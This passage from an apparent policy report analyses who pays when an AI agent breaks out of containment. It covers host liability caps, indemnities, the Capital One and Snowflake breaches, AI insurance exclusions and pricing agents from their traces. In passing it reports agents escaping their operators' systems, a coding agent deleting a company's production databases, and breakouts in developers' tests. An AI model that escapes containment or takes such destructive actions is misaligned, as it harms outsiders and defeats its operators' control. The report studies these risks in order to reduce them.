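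Shavell also points out that firms with few assets take up risky activities too often. Suppose the agent is worth $150,000 a year to Larkfield but causes $200,000 of expected harm when run without precautions. Society would be $50,000 better off without it, but Larkfield expects to pay only $40,000 in damages, so it gains $110,000 before hosting fees. With both precautions, the agent would be worth running because its $150,000 value exceeds the $105,000 total.

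### Why splitting the loss does not work

If Larkfield and the host each owed a share of the $10 million regardless of how careful it had been, no division would make both of them act. This would be true even if both could pay and neither ever escaped liability.

Once the host has safer defaults, tighter containment would cost Larkfield $60,000 and prevent $75,000 of expected losses, so Larkfield will spend the money only if it bears at least 80% of the loss. Once Larkfield has tightened its containment, the safer defaults would cost the host $20,000 and prevent $25,000 of expected losses, so the host must also bear at least 80%. For both to take these precautions, their shares would have to add up to at least 160% of the loss.

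Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this kind of problem for teams that share what they produce. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Nobody can see how hard each member works, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. A member will make the right effort only if slacking that costs the team a dollar also costs that member about a dollar. Since nobody knows who slacked, each member's pay must fall by about a dollar. In a team of five, total pay would have to fall by about $5 for each dollar of lost output, but simply sharing the output lowers total pay by only $1.

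The team can solve this by sharing out only part of what it produces. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed sum if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise, and the members never receive the full value of their output. After a breakout, the equivalent would be to make Larkfield and the host pay $8 million each. Oakes would receive its $10 million, and the remaining $6 million would go elsewhere, perhaps to the state. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that harsh all-or-nothing penalties stop working when chance affects the result. A breakout can happen to a careful firm, and an $8 million penalty for bad luck might drive useful agents off the market.

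A court that can see what each firm did could do better by making a careless firm pay the whole $10 million if the other firm was careful. Skipping containment would then cost Larkfield an expected $100,000 a year, and skipping safer defaults would cost the host $50,000. Both firms would take these precautions if they had the money to pay and no cap protected them. Besides helping to settle blame after a breakout, records of an agent's actions and of each firm's tests can therefore make it possible to hold each firm fully responsible for its own part.

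### Indemnities and moral hazard

Shavell's model of moral hazard in insurance shows that coverage can weaken a firm's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is. If the firm is fully insured and the insurer observes nothing, the firm takes no care.

An uncapped indemnity makes Larkfield something like an insurer of its host, but a poorly placed one. An insurance company can inspect a customer, charge it more or refuse to cover it. Larkfield can't inspect AWS's internal controls and receives no premium that it could raise if those controls got worse.

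The indemnity can remove the host's financial reason to adopt safer defaults. Suppose that, after a breakout, Oakes would win $3 million from the host. Safer defaults cost the host $20,000 a year and cut the annual chance of that loss from 2% to 1%, which saves it an expected $30,000 a year. If the host can recover $2 million of the judgment from Larkfield, its own exposure falls to $1 million. The defaults then save it only $10,000 a year, so it stops paying for them.

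Larkfield doesn't become more careful in return, because it has the same $2 million to lose as before it signed the indemnity. The contract removes the host's incentive to take care without adding to anyone else's. Pommey (2026) makes a related point about regulators penalizing the members of a firm. How a regulator divides the penalties among them matters only if some member can't pay all the penalties it might impose.

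An indemnity is much less worrying when it comes from a rich and careful tenant. That tenant can pay for the loss it takes over from the host, so it has more reason to improve its own containment. It could also negotiate the host's settings as part of the deal. The danger is greatest where hosts have many small customers on standard terms.

### Hosts whose tenants cannot pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform with two kinds of business customer, harmful and safe, that it can't tell apart without checking. If the harmful ones can't pay for much of the damage they cause, and the platform isn't liable either, it admits them and checks nobody, because their fees are worth as much to it as anyone else's. The main examples are social networks and online shops, but the analysis also covers harm to bystanders, so it applies reasonably well to a host and its tenants.

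The earlier numbers fit this model. Every tenant has $2 million and an agent worth $150,000 a year. Careful tenants spend $60,000 on containment and expect to pay $10,000 in damages, so they will pay the host up to $80,000. The host charges every tenant $80,000 because it can't tell which ones are careful. Ignoring running costs, the host's yearly profit or loss on each careless tenant depends on how much it owes after a breakout beyond the tenant's $2 million.

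| Host's liability per breakout | Host's yearly result from a careless tenant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gains $80,000 |
| $6.5 million | Loses $50,000 |
| $8 million, everything the tenant can't pay | Loses $80,000 |

A careless tenant costs society $50,000 a year, so liability of $6.5 million gives the host the right incentive to find and remove it. With liability of $8 million, the host would spend too much on checks because it would ignore the $30,000 profit the tenant makes. With no liability, the host would want to keep the tenant.

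A higher fee wouldn't solve the problem either, because careful tenants, who earn less from their agents after paying for containment, would leave first. Careless tenants would leave first only if tenants had more than $4 million at stake.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) conclude that the economic case for protecting platforms from liability is unsound, partly because many of the people who misuse platforms can't pay. For cloud hosts, the argument for liability seems strongest when the tenant is small. Holding the host liable adds little if the tenant is a large bank that will pay for all the harm its agent causes.

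But a host with more liability would also have more reason to block agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that act inside a user's online account. In the model, users and agent makers invest too little in useful automation if the platform can shut agents out at will, but agent makers invest too little in safety if users have full control, because some of the harm falls on others. A host that owed $8 million for each breakout might refuse small customers who want to run agents, including the careful ones.

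### Capital One and AWS, 2019

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from AWS storage that the bank Capital One rented. Capital One learned of the theft in July, when a stranger emailed the bank about data posted online.

Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let Thompson obtain temporary credentials from a service that AWS provides to its virtual machines. AWS said that its own systems had worked as designed and that the firewall was the customer's responsibility, which is how shared responsibility normally works. But in October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had addressed this kind of attack years earlier.

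The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action by its customers. The settlement also ended their claims against Amazon, which they had sued too.

AWS released a safer version of its credential service in November 2019, less than four months after Capital One announced the breach, but customers had to opt in. In November 2023, AWS said that new types of virtual machine released from mid-2024 would use only the safer version by default. The new default arrived almost five years after the breach became public.

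### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake runs a service that companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter its customers' accounts. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated with Snowflake, told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster's parent company and the telephone company AT&T, from which the criminals stole records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers.

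Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. The accounts the criminals entered did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier. Snowflake therefore held its customers responsible. The customers could fairly reply that their administrators had no way at the time to require the second step for all staff, because each user had to turn it on.

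Snowflake's customers again paid much of the publicly known cost. AT&T agreed to pay $28 million over the stolen call records as part of a larger settlement, and Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million. People whose data was stolen also sued Snowflake.

Snowflake changed its settings much faster than AWS had. In July 2024, it let administrators require the second login step. It made that step the default for people using accounts created from October 2024, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins on older accounts.

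### What the breaches can prove

In both cases, the host attributed the breach to its customers' choices, the customers paid large sums, and the host later introduced a setting that would have made the attack harder. We would expect this pattern if passing losses on to customers made hosts less careful. A host that expected to pay for such breaches might have changed its defaults before one happened.

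But there are other explanations. AWS's customers ran a huge amount of older software that relied on the original credential service, and switching it off could have broken that software. Snowflake faced many angry customers at once, while AWS had one famous victim. Perhaps neither host fully understood the risk until it saw the damage.

Testing the theory would require a comparison group, such as hosts with similar technology and customers but different liability. No such group exists for these breaches. Google and Microsoft offer a rough comparison. Their cloud contracts also limited their liability, but according to the senators, they had protected customers from this type of attack years before AWS did, so liability caps alone can't explain why AWS was slower.

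The Capital One case is also a reason not to expect too much from liability. The company could afford to pay for its mistake, and did, though its insurance covered up to $400 million of such costs. Being liable didn't stop it from making the mistake. Greater liability gives a company more reason to look for errors but doesn't guarantee that it will find them.

The breaches are even weaker evidence about harm to outsiders like Oakes. The thieves were people, and most of the victims were the hosts' customers or those customers' own customers. A host has a commercial reason to look after its customers that doesn't extend to protecting a stranger from one of them.

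### Evidence from other industries

No published study seems to have measured how a liability cap or an indemnity changes what a cloud company or its customers spend on security. The effect would be hard to measure because contracts are often confidential, many caps are nearly identical, and companies rarely publish their security budgets.

The closest good evidence comes from a study of pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to compare subsidiaries. Toxic emissions were 5% to 9% higher at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection than at the others. The increase seemed to come from lower investment in pollution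 control rather than higher production.

The study supports the theory fairly strongly because it had a comparison group and found the expected change in spending. Its setting is closer to that of a tenant that can't pay than to that of a host whose liability is capped, but in both cases a company can cause harm without bearing all of its cost. Pollution is usually much more frequent and easier to measure than a breakout, so the 5% to 9% figure can't serve as an estimate for agents.

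*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund a customer unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer to prove the bank wrong. British banks suffered more fraud, even though American banks spent less on security. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a security budget can be a poor measure of care, because a bank that doesn't bear the loss may spend on the wrong things.

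In October 2015, American card networks introduced a contract rule that moved the cost of certain counterfeit-card fraud to shops that had not installed chip readers. The rule put the loss on businesses that could prevent it. Visa counted 392,000 business locations that accepted chip cards just before the change and 3.7 million in 2019. Banks were also sending out chip cards at the time, which would have encouraged some shops to upgrade anyway. But petrol pumps, whose deadline the networks postponed to 2021, lagged far behind shops, which makes it more likely that the rule itself mattered.

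Studies of caps on medical malpractice damages have found mixed results. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) found more complications in childbirth after American states capped some damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no clear fall in the quality of treatment after similar caps. Doctors also have professional standards and licences to protect, and their insurers pay most of the damages. A cap may therefore matter less to a doctor than to a small software company that pays damages itself.

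Passing on losses seems likely to make hosts and tenants less careful with AI agents too, but nobody knows by how much. The effect is probably largest for measures that are expensive for a host or tenant and mainly protect outsiders.

### What still makes firms careful

A firm that escapes damages can still lose money from a breakout. For the rich tenant in the example, containment costs $15,000 a year more than it saves. If each breakout also cost the tenant $1 million in lost customers and repairs, containment would save it another $15,000 a year, enough to cover the difference. The host's shortfall is $17,000, which would be covered if each breakout cost it $1.7 million in lost business. These are plausible sums for a large company. Such losses wouldn't cover Larkfield's shortfall if its $2 million already includes the value of its business, because it would lose all of that to Oakes anyway.

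Reputation gives a company the most reason to take care when customers learn of a failure and think it could happen to them. Kamiya, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied cyberattacks on American companies and found that when an attack exposed consumers' financial information, shareholders lost far more than its direct cost. Sales growth also fell at large companies and retailers. They found no significant fall in company value when an attack did not expose such information.

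Snowflake's sales suggest that customers may forgive a host quite quickly. Its product revenue grew by about 30% in the financial year that included the breaches. Growth had been faster the year before, but it was already slowing, so the breaches may not have caused the difference. But moving a company's data to another host is expensive, so angry customers may stay for years.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that markets discipline companies better for harm from their products than for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. It also lists other pressures that can make firms less careful, such as a race for market share and the hope of a government rescue. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in concluding that markets need help, but the point about outsiders is sound. Larkfield's hotels might never hear that its agent had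 damaged Oakes's records, and some might not care if their own bookings still worked.

Regulators can punish harm that customers overlook. The $80 million fine gave Capital One a reason to improve its controls even if no customer left, and the fines in the EU's AI Act could have a similar effect on developers. But fines, like damages, are a weaker deterrent when the company can't pay them. Publicity can also help. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that state laws requiring companies to report breaches cut identity theft by about 6%.

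Harm to the operator's own systems may be the most reliable incentive for care, because the operator bears the loss even if nobody sues or finds out. OpenAI faced rebuilding and training delays after its agents broke out, which gives it a strong reason to improve containment, but mainly through precautions that protect its own machines. If an agent leaves its operator's systems untouched but deletes a stranger's records, the operator loses almost nothing unless the stranger finds out who did it.

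## What insurers cover and what they refuse

After a breakout, the victim may get money sooner from its own insurer than from anyone it could sue. Oakes, the payments company in the earlier example, could claim on its cyber policy without knowing whose agent had damaged its records. Larkfield, which ran the agent, might have no policy that clearly covers Oakes's claim against it.

### Which policy pays for which loss

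Cyber insurance covers the costs of digital incidents, including business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigations and legal fees. Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a claim, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Professional liability insurance pays when a mistake in a firm's work costs somebody else money, and the law firm Fenwick notes that the version for technology companies could cover software errors. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage.

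| Policy | What it could pay after the breakout | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Oakes's cyber policy | Oakes's investigation, recovery and lost income | Deductible, waiting period and limit |
| Larkfield's cyber policy | Larkfield's own recovery, and some claims over leaked data | The agent may have used access that Larkfield gave it |
| Larkfield's professional liability policy | Damages and legal costs | Oakes never bought a service from Larkfield |
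| Larkfield's general liability policy | Injuries and physical damage | Deleted records and lost revenue usually don't count |

The general liability policy would probably help least. Since 2001, the standard American form has not treated electronic data as tangible property, so deleting Oakes's records would generally not count as property damage.

Many professional liability policies also exclude debts that a firm took on only by contract. An insurer might therefore pay Oakes's claim but refuse to pay what Larkfield owes its host, AWS, under its uncapped indemnity.

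An insurer that sues in its customer's place faces the same limits as the customer. If a fault at AWS had contributed to the breakout, Larkfield's insurer could recover at most $300,000 from AWS, the same liability cap that applies to Larkfield. Insuring Larkfield therefore does little to make AWS more careful.

### Losses without an intruder

Insurers wrote most cyber policies for security events, such as a stranger breaking into a server, but an agent can cause a loss without one. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the incident to show how hard it can be to find the right policy. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

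A breakout can look like a hacking incident under Oakes's policy, because Oakes had an intruder, and like a software mistake under Larkfield's, because the program was Larkfield's own and ran on Larkfield's account.

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares silent AI cover with the "silent cyber" problem of about twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

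Silence in a policy can favour the customer, because courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But Larkfield might have to sue its insurer to find out whether it is covered. Silence is also a problem for the insurer, which has charged nothing for the risk and doesn't know how many of its customers run agents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to agents is silent, meaning that policies neither expressly cover nor exclude it. The paper cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap only suggests that underwriters are overconfident. Trout's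 employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, as would the insurers and brokers that employ several co-authors.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. It proposed three AI exclusions to take effect on January 1, 2026, as PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported in part. Insurers can choose whether to use them.

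| ISO form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. This definition includes the models behind most agents, but also chatbots that only answer questions.

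"Arising out of" is a broad phrase. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing cause. The wording also isn't limited to the customer's own AI. Suppose Larkfield's agent switches off the heating in an office building, and burst pipes flood the shop next door. The building owner's insurer could refuse to cover the shop's claim, even though the owner has never used an agent. A court might not accept that reading, but the owner would have to pay to dispute the refusal.

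AI exclusions in general liability policies matter less when a breakout only damages data, because those policies rarely covered such damage anyway. Exclusions in professional liability policies could hurt operators more. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written one for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Trout and his co-authors report that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

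Insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). That seems less true of cyber insurance. In August, Reuters found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording. QBE said it still covers a conventional cyber incident triggered by AI, and Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" to its cyber policy in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are also explicitly naming AI as covered, while American insurers focus on exclusions.

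Some insurers may also not count an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. The DN42 agent's AWS bill could easily go uncovered for that reason.

### Policies written for agents

Companies can now buy AI cover as a separate policy or as an addition to an existing one, often with its own lower limit. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer cover for problems such as models that underperform, produce made-up information or infringe intellectual property. Trout and his co-authors put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. A $50 million limit would easily pay Oakes's $10 million, but only if the policy covers harm to outsiders from a breakout, and a policy that pays when a model gives a customer wrong answers might not.

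Trout and his co-authors recommend asking applicants how much the agent can do without approval, what it can access, and who is responsible for it. They also suggest checking that the agent meets a "rule of two", under which it should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. If Larkfield's agent reads hotel descriptions written by strangers and edits listings, for example, it should have no access to guests' details.

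Insurers can rely on outside certification instead of checking everything themselves. Of the four standards the same report compares, only AIUC-1 requires minimum scores on performance tests, repeated every quarter. AIUC-1 comes from the lead author's employer, so the comparison deserves some caution. Quarterly tests are still much more useful than an annual questionnaire, because an operator can change an agent's model or permissions in an afternoon.

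### How a premium changes Larkfield's choice

Suppose an insurer offers Larkfield $10 million of cover, enough to pay Oakes in full. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium equals the expected loss, which is $200,000 a year without the $60,000 containment and $50,000 a year with it.

| Premium | Yearly cost without containment | Yearly cost with containment | Larkfield buys containment? |
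|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, or $50,000 if Larkfield proves containment | $200,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 either way | $200,000 | $260,000 | No |

With the discount, Larkfield gains $90,000 a year from containment after paying for it, so the two firms could spend up to that much on inspections and still come out ahead. With a flat premium, Larkfield has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance, when containment protected its $2 million in assets. A deductible wouldn't solve this, because even if Larkfield had to pay the first $2 million of any loss, containment would save it only $30,000 a year.

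The premium can also deter a company from running an agent that isn't worth its risk. Larkfield's agent earns $150,000 a year, so Larkfield would not run it at a premium of $200,000, but would at a total cost of $110,000. Larkfield could also pay its host $20,000 to add safer defaults, if the insurer then cut the premium from $50,000 to $25,000.

But Larkfield has little reason to buy the policy, because its limited assets keep its expected loss at $40,000 a year without insurance or containment. It would probably insure only if a customer, a host or the law required it. The amount required would also affect whether containment was worth the cost. With $1 million of cover, containment would save Larkfield $15,000 in premiums and $30,000 in its own expected losses, which is less than containment costs.

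### When insurers reduce losses and when they only pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurance makes the world safer, despite moral hazard, under two conditions. Firms must be taking too little care to begin with, and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages.

Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. They tend to make that effort when a few large policies expose them to very large losses. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. For small policies, an inspection can cost more than it saves, so insurers often collect premiums and learn the risk from claims. For Larkfield's $10 million policy, an insurer might well require only a questionnaire.

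The type of insurer also matters for preventing accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, also have a good record, because the customers keep the savings from preventing accidents. In a competitive market, by contrast, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer can lose that customer to a rival offering a lower price.

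The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it can reduce rare disasters, such as leaking storage tanks, but may increase frequent small spills.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping its customer avoid blame. Trout cites research finding that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches. This is a serious risk with agents, since an agent's records may be the only proof of what it did. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. Under negligence, an insurer may resist better safety standards because they make its customers easier to blame.

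### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares two ways a government could require AI firms to buy insurance.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | Many, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
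| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Insuring through the firm's own subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

He expects the broad version to change little. Insurers would compete for customers, underprice the cover and spread their attention over thousands of small policies. The biggest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, and nobody outside those companies would check their work.

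Under the narrow version, one insurer would specialise in a few developers and have billions of dollars at stake. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and he expects few to offer more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers share the risk in a compulsory pool if the developers didn't.

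Critics doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one, because they have struggled to do this in cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers can still require precautions, as cyber insurers did with a second login step. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from taking on too much risky work. The reply is reasonable, but a crude premium is close to the flat premium in the example, which gave Larkfield no reason to pay for containment.

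Insurers might also lobby for laws that limit what their customers owe. Trout cites a study that found insurers had surprisingly little influence on the liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. But a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers could lobby with more determination than the insurers in that study.

He accepts that private oversight could crowd out public regulation, but thinks the two can also support each other. American car insurers, for instance, lobbied the government to require airbags.

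The argument for a deep mandate is persuasive for catastrophes, but such a mandate would do little for Oakes, whose $10 million loss is far too small to count as one and whose attacker is a hotel-software company. A broad mandate might not make Larkfield more careful, but it could at least get Oakes compensated. Trout gives that benefit less weight than a victim would because he judges mandates mainly by whether they prevent harm.

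### Pricing an agent from its records

Insurers have few past claims to help them price coverage for AI agents. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose basing prices on agents' traces, the records of what they did, and call this trace-economic underwriting. Each price depends on the customer, the task and the agent's actions, since the same model could be harmless in a test but cause ruinous losses at a bank.

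A program first sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores each action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Reversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The scores feed into an estimate of the expected claim:

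expected claim = p × v × (1 − r) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the records tie the loss to the agent, r is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. Suppose p is 2%, v is 0.8, r is 0, S is $400,000, D is $50,000 and C is $300,000. The loss minus the deductible is $350,000, which exceeds the limit, so the insurer pays at most $300,000. The expected claim is therefore 0.02 × 0.8 × $300,000, or $4,800.

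Xu and his co-authors tested a new pricing method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records from coding agents. In the simulation, the method's price differed from the expected claim by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 when every user of a model paid the same price. The uniform price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and subsidized financial firms by up to $55,000.

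On the real records, stopping or reviewing risky actions before they happened cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while better prices alone did not prevent any losses. The method required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection.

These results are promising, but they don't show that an insurer could use the prices today. The loss sizes come from public incidents and assumptions, not settled insurance claims. The simulated losses also follow rules written for the study, so part of the method's accuracy is built in. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, but that doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On real coding records, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

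The method also works only for agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, so it is poorly suited to pricing breakouts, in which an agent leaves its role. The estimate starts from the customer's own assets, and an insurer can't tell from Larkfield's assets how much its agent could cost Oakes. The records could still help an insurer check that containment is in place, which is all the $150,000 discount requires.

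### One failure, many customers

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 tenants like Larkfield, none with containment, and collects $200 million a year in premiums. It can expect about 20 breakouts a year, costing $10 million each. More than 35 would be extremely unusual, so another $150 million in reserve would nearly always be enough.

Now suppose every tenant uses the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a flaw in it causes a breakout at all of them. The average yearly loss is still $200 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion, or fifty years of premiums, in a bad one. Xu and his co-authors show mathematically why signing up more customers doesn't help. With independent breakouts, the typical yearly swing in the average claim is about $44,000 per customer and shrinks as the insurer grows.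 With the shared flaw, it stays at $1.4 million however many customers there are.

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. According to Trout et al., three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing. A flaw in one host's barriers between tenants could let many agents out at once. Many software companies keep a second developer's model as a backup, but this helps more with an outage than with a model that keeps running and causes harm.

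Cyber insurers have survived events that hit many policyholders at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as a sign that cyber insurers price such events fairly well, though he adds that low coverage limits and exclusions also protected them.

Insurers are using the same protections for AI, including exclusions for failures at the company that supplies the model. These exclusions keep the insurer solvent but leave Larkfield uninsured against the failure it can do least to prevent. They could also be hard to apply. After a breakout, the insurer would blame the model to avoid paying, and Larkfield would blame its own settings to stay covered. In court against the developer, Larkfield would argue the opposite.

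Per-event limits can be just as contentious. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The dispute over how to count the incidents in Irregular's tests raises the same problem. If a policy had a limit of $10 million per event, the people harmed by three breakouts from one flaw could recover up to $10 million if the breakouts counted as one event, or $30 million if they counted as three.

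## Contracts and laws that would move the loss

Moving a loss to another firm makes that firm more careful only if it can pay and has some way to prevent the loss. Larkfield, the hotel-software company in the running example, has $2 million to pay for a $10 million breakout, and its host owes it at most $300,000. Larkfield and its host could change some of this in their contract, but they have little reason to protect Oakes, which isn't part of the negotiation. Most designs that would help Oakes therefore need a law, or a powerful customer or insurer that insists on them.

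### Higher caps and direct claims

A host could accept a higher cap on its liability for what a tenant has to pay outsiders after a breakout that the host helped cause. Large customers already ask for something similar for data breaches. Safer defaults cost the host $20,000 a year and pay for themselves only if it has at least $2 million at stake. A cap of three years' fees, or $900,000, would be too low to justify them, because they would then be worth only $9,000 a year to the host. The tenant's indemnity would also have to exclude the host's own faults, or the host could claim the money back from the tenant.

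Hosts can object that one flaw could lead a thousand tenants to claim $2 million each, or $2 billion in total. A second limit of, say, $200 million on all claims from one event would largely address this. But no cap helps tenants if the host's platform worked as it should, because the host then owes nothing.

A clause that lets outsiders claim directly would help Oakes more. Larkfield would promise its host to keep its agents within certain limits, and the contract would allow any firm harmed by a breach to sue on that promise. English law has enforced such clauses since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, and American courts generally do so if the parties clearly meant to benefit the outsider. Oakes would not have to prove negligence, and it would have much less trouble recovering purely financial losses, which contract law routinely compensates.

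Larkfield and its host gain nothing by giving a stranger this right. European data protection law offers a possible solution. Companies that send personal data out of the EU often rely on standard contract clauses, and the people whose data is sent can enforce many of these clauses themselves. The companies accept this because they need a lawful basis for the transfer. An AI developer could likewise refuse to hire a testing firm unless the contract between them gave direct rights to the owner of any system that a test reached by mistake.

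### Refunds and limits that the host can check

AWS forgave 71% of the DN42 bill even though the operator had given the agent full access. A host could instead promise to forgive runaway charges only for customers who had set narrow permissions and a spending alert. Suppose a hobbyist has a 10% chance each year of a $6,531 bill, and these precautions would prevent it. If the hobbyist expects a 71% refund regardless, the precautions save about $189 a year on average. If the refund depends on them, they save $653. Microsoft already sets a similar condition for copyright claims, promising to defend customers of its AI products only if they use its content filters.

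Beginners are the least likely to know about these precautions, so they could pay the largest bills. The host can prevent this by turning the precautions on by default. It would then also have a reason to make them work, because it would pay when they failed. None of this helps Oakes, whose loss is separate from Larkfield's computing bill.

Containment duties in the lease would help Oakes. The lease could limit how many machines an agent may start and which outside addresses it may contact, and bar the agent from holding credentials that can change those limits. The host can check all of this from settings it already stores, without reading the tenant's data.

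Zhang and Xu propose a comparable system, certified delegation, for agents that act inside a user's online account. An agent qualifies if, for example, the user can revoke its access, it leaves an audit trail and respects limits on traffic. The platform cannot refuse a qualified agent merely because it is automated, but it may refuse others. In their simulations, this works better than giving either the platform or the user full control, although the numbers are only illustrative. A host that adopted the idea could demand containment without turning away every small customer that runs agents.

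A host may still prefer not to check a tenant's settings. American courts can hold a company liable if it takes on a safety inspection to protect others and does it carelessly, so a host's lawyers might advise it to know as little as possible. A law could state that checking does not by itself create liability.

### Insurance as a condition of renting

A host could require proof of insurance before it lets a tenant run agents. Amazon has a similar rule for its online marketplace, where sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month must carry $1 million of liability insurance.

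That amount would be too low to make Larkfield buy containment. Even if its insurer lowered the premium in return for containment, Larkfield would need more than $2 million of cover before it saved more than containment costs.

Weil and Arnold (2025) stress in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. A tenant that never expects to pay Oakes has nothing to insure, and an insurer has no reason to inspect it.

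An insurance requirement could also amount to a ban if insurers refuse to cover agents. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls for government action to build up the market. A host could also reduce the problem by buying one large policy for all its tenants and charging each a share. This might improve inspections, because insurers tend to pay more attention to large policies. But it would concentrate in one policy the risk that a single flaw affects every tenant at once.

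### Promises that pay automatically

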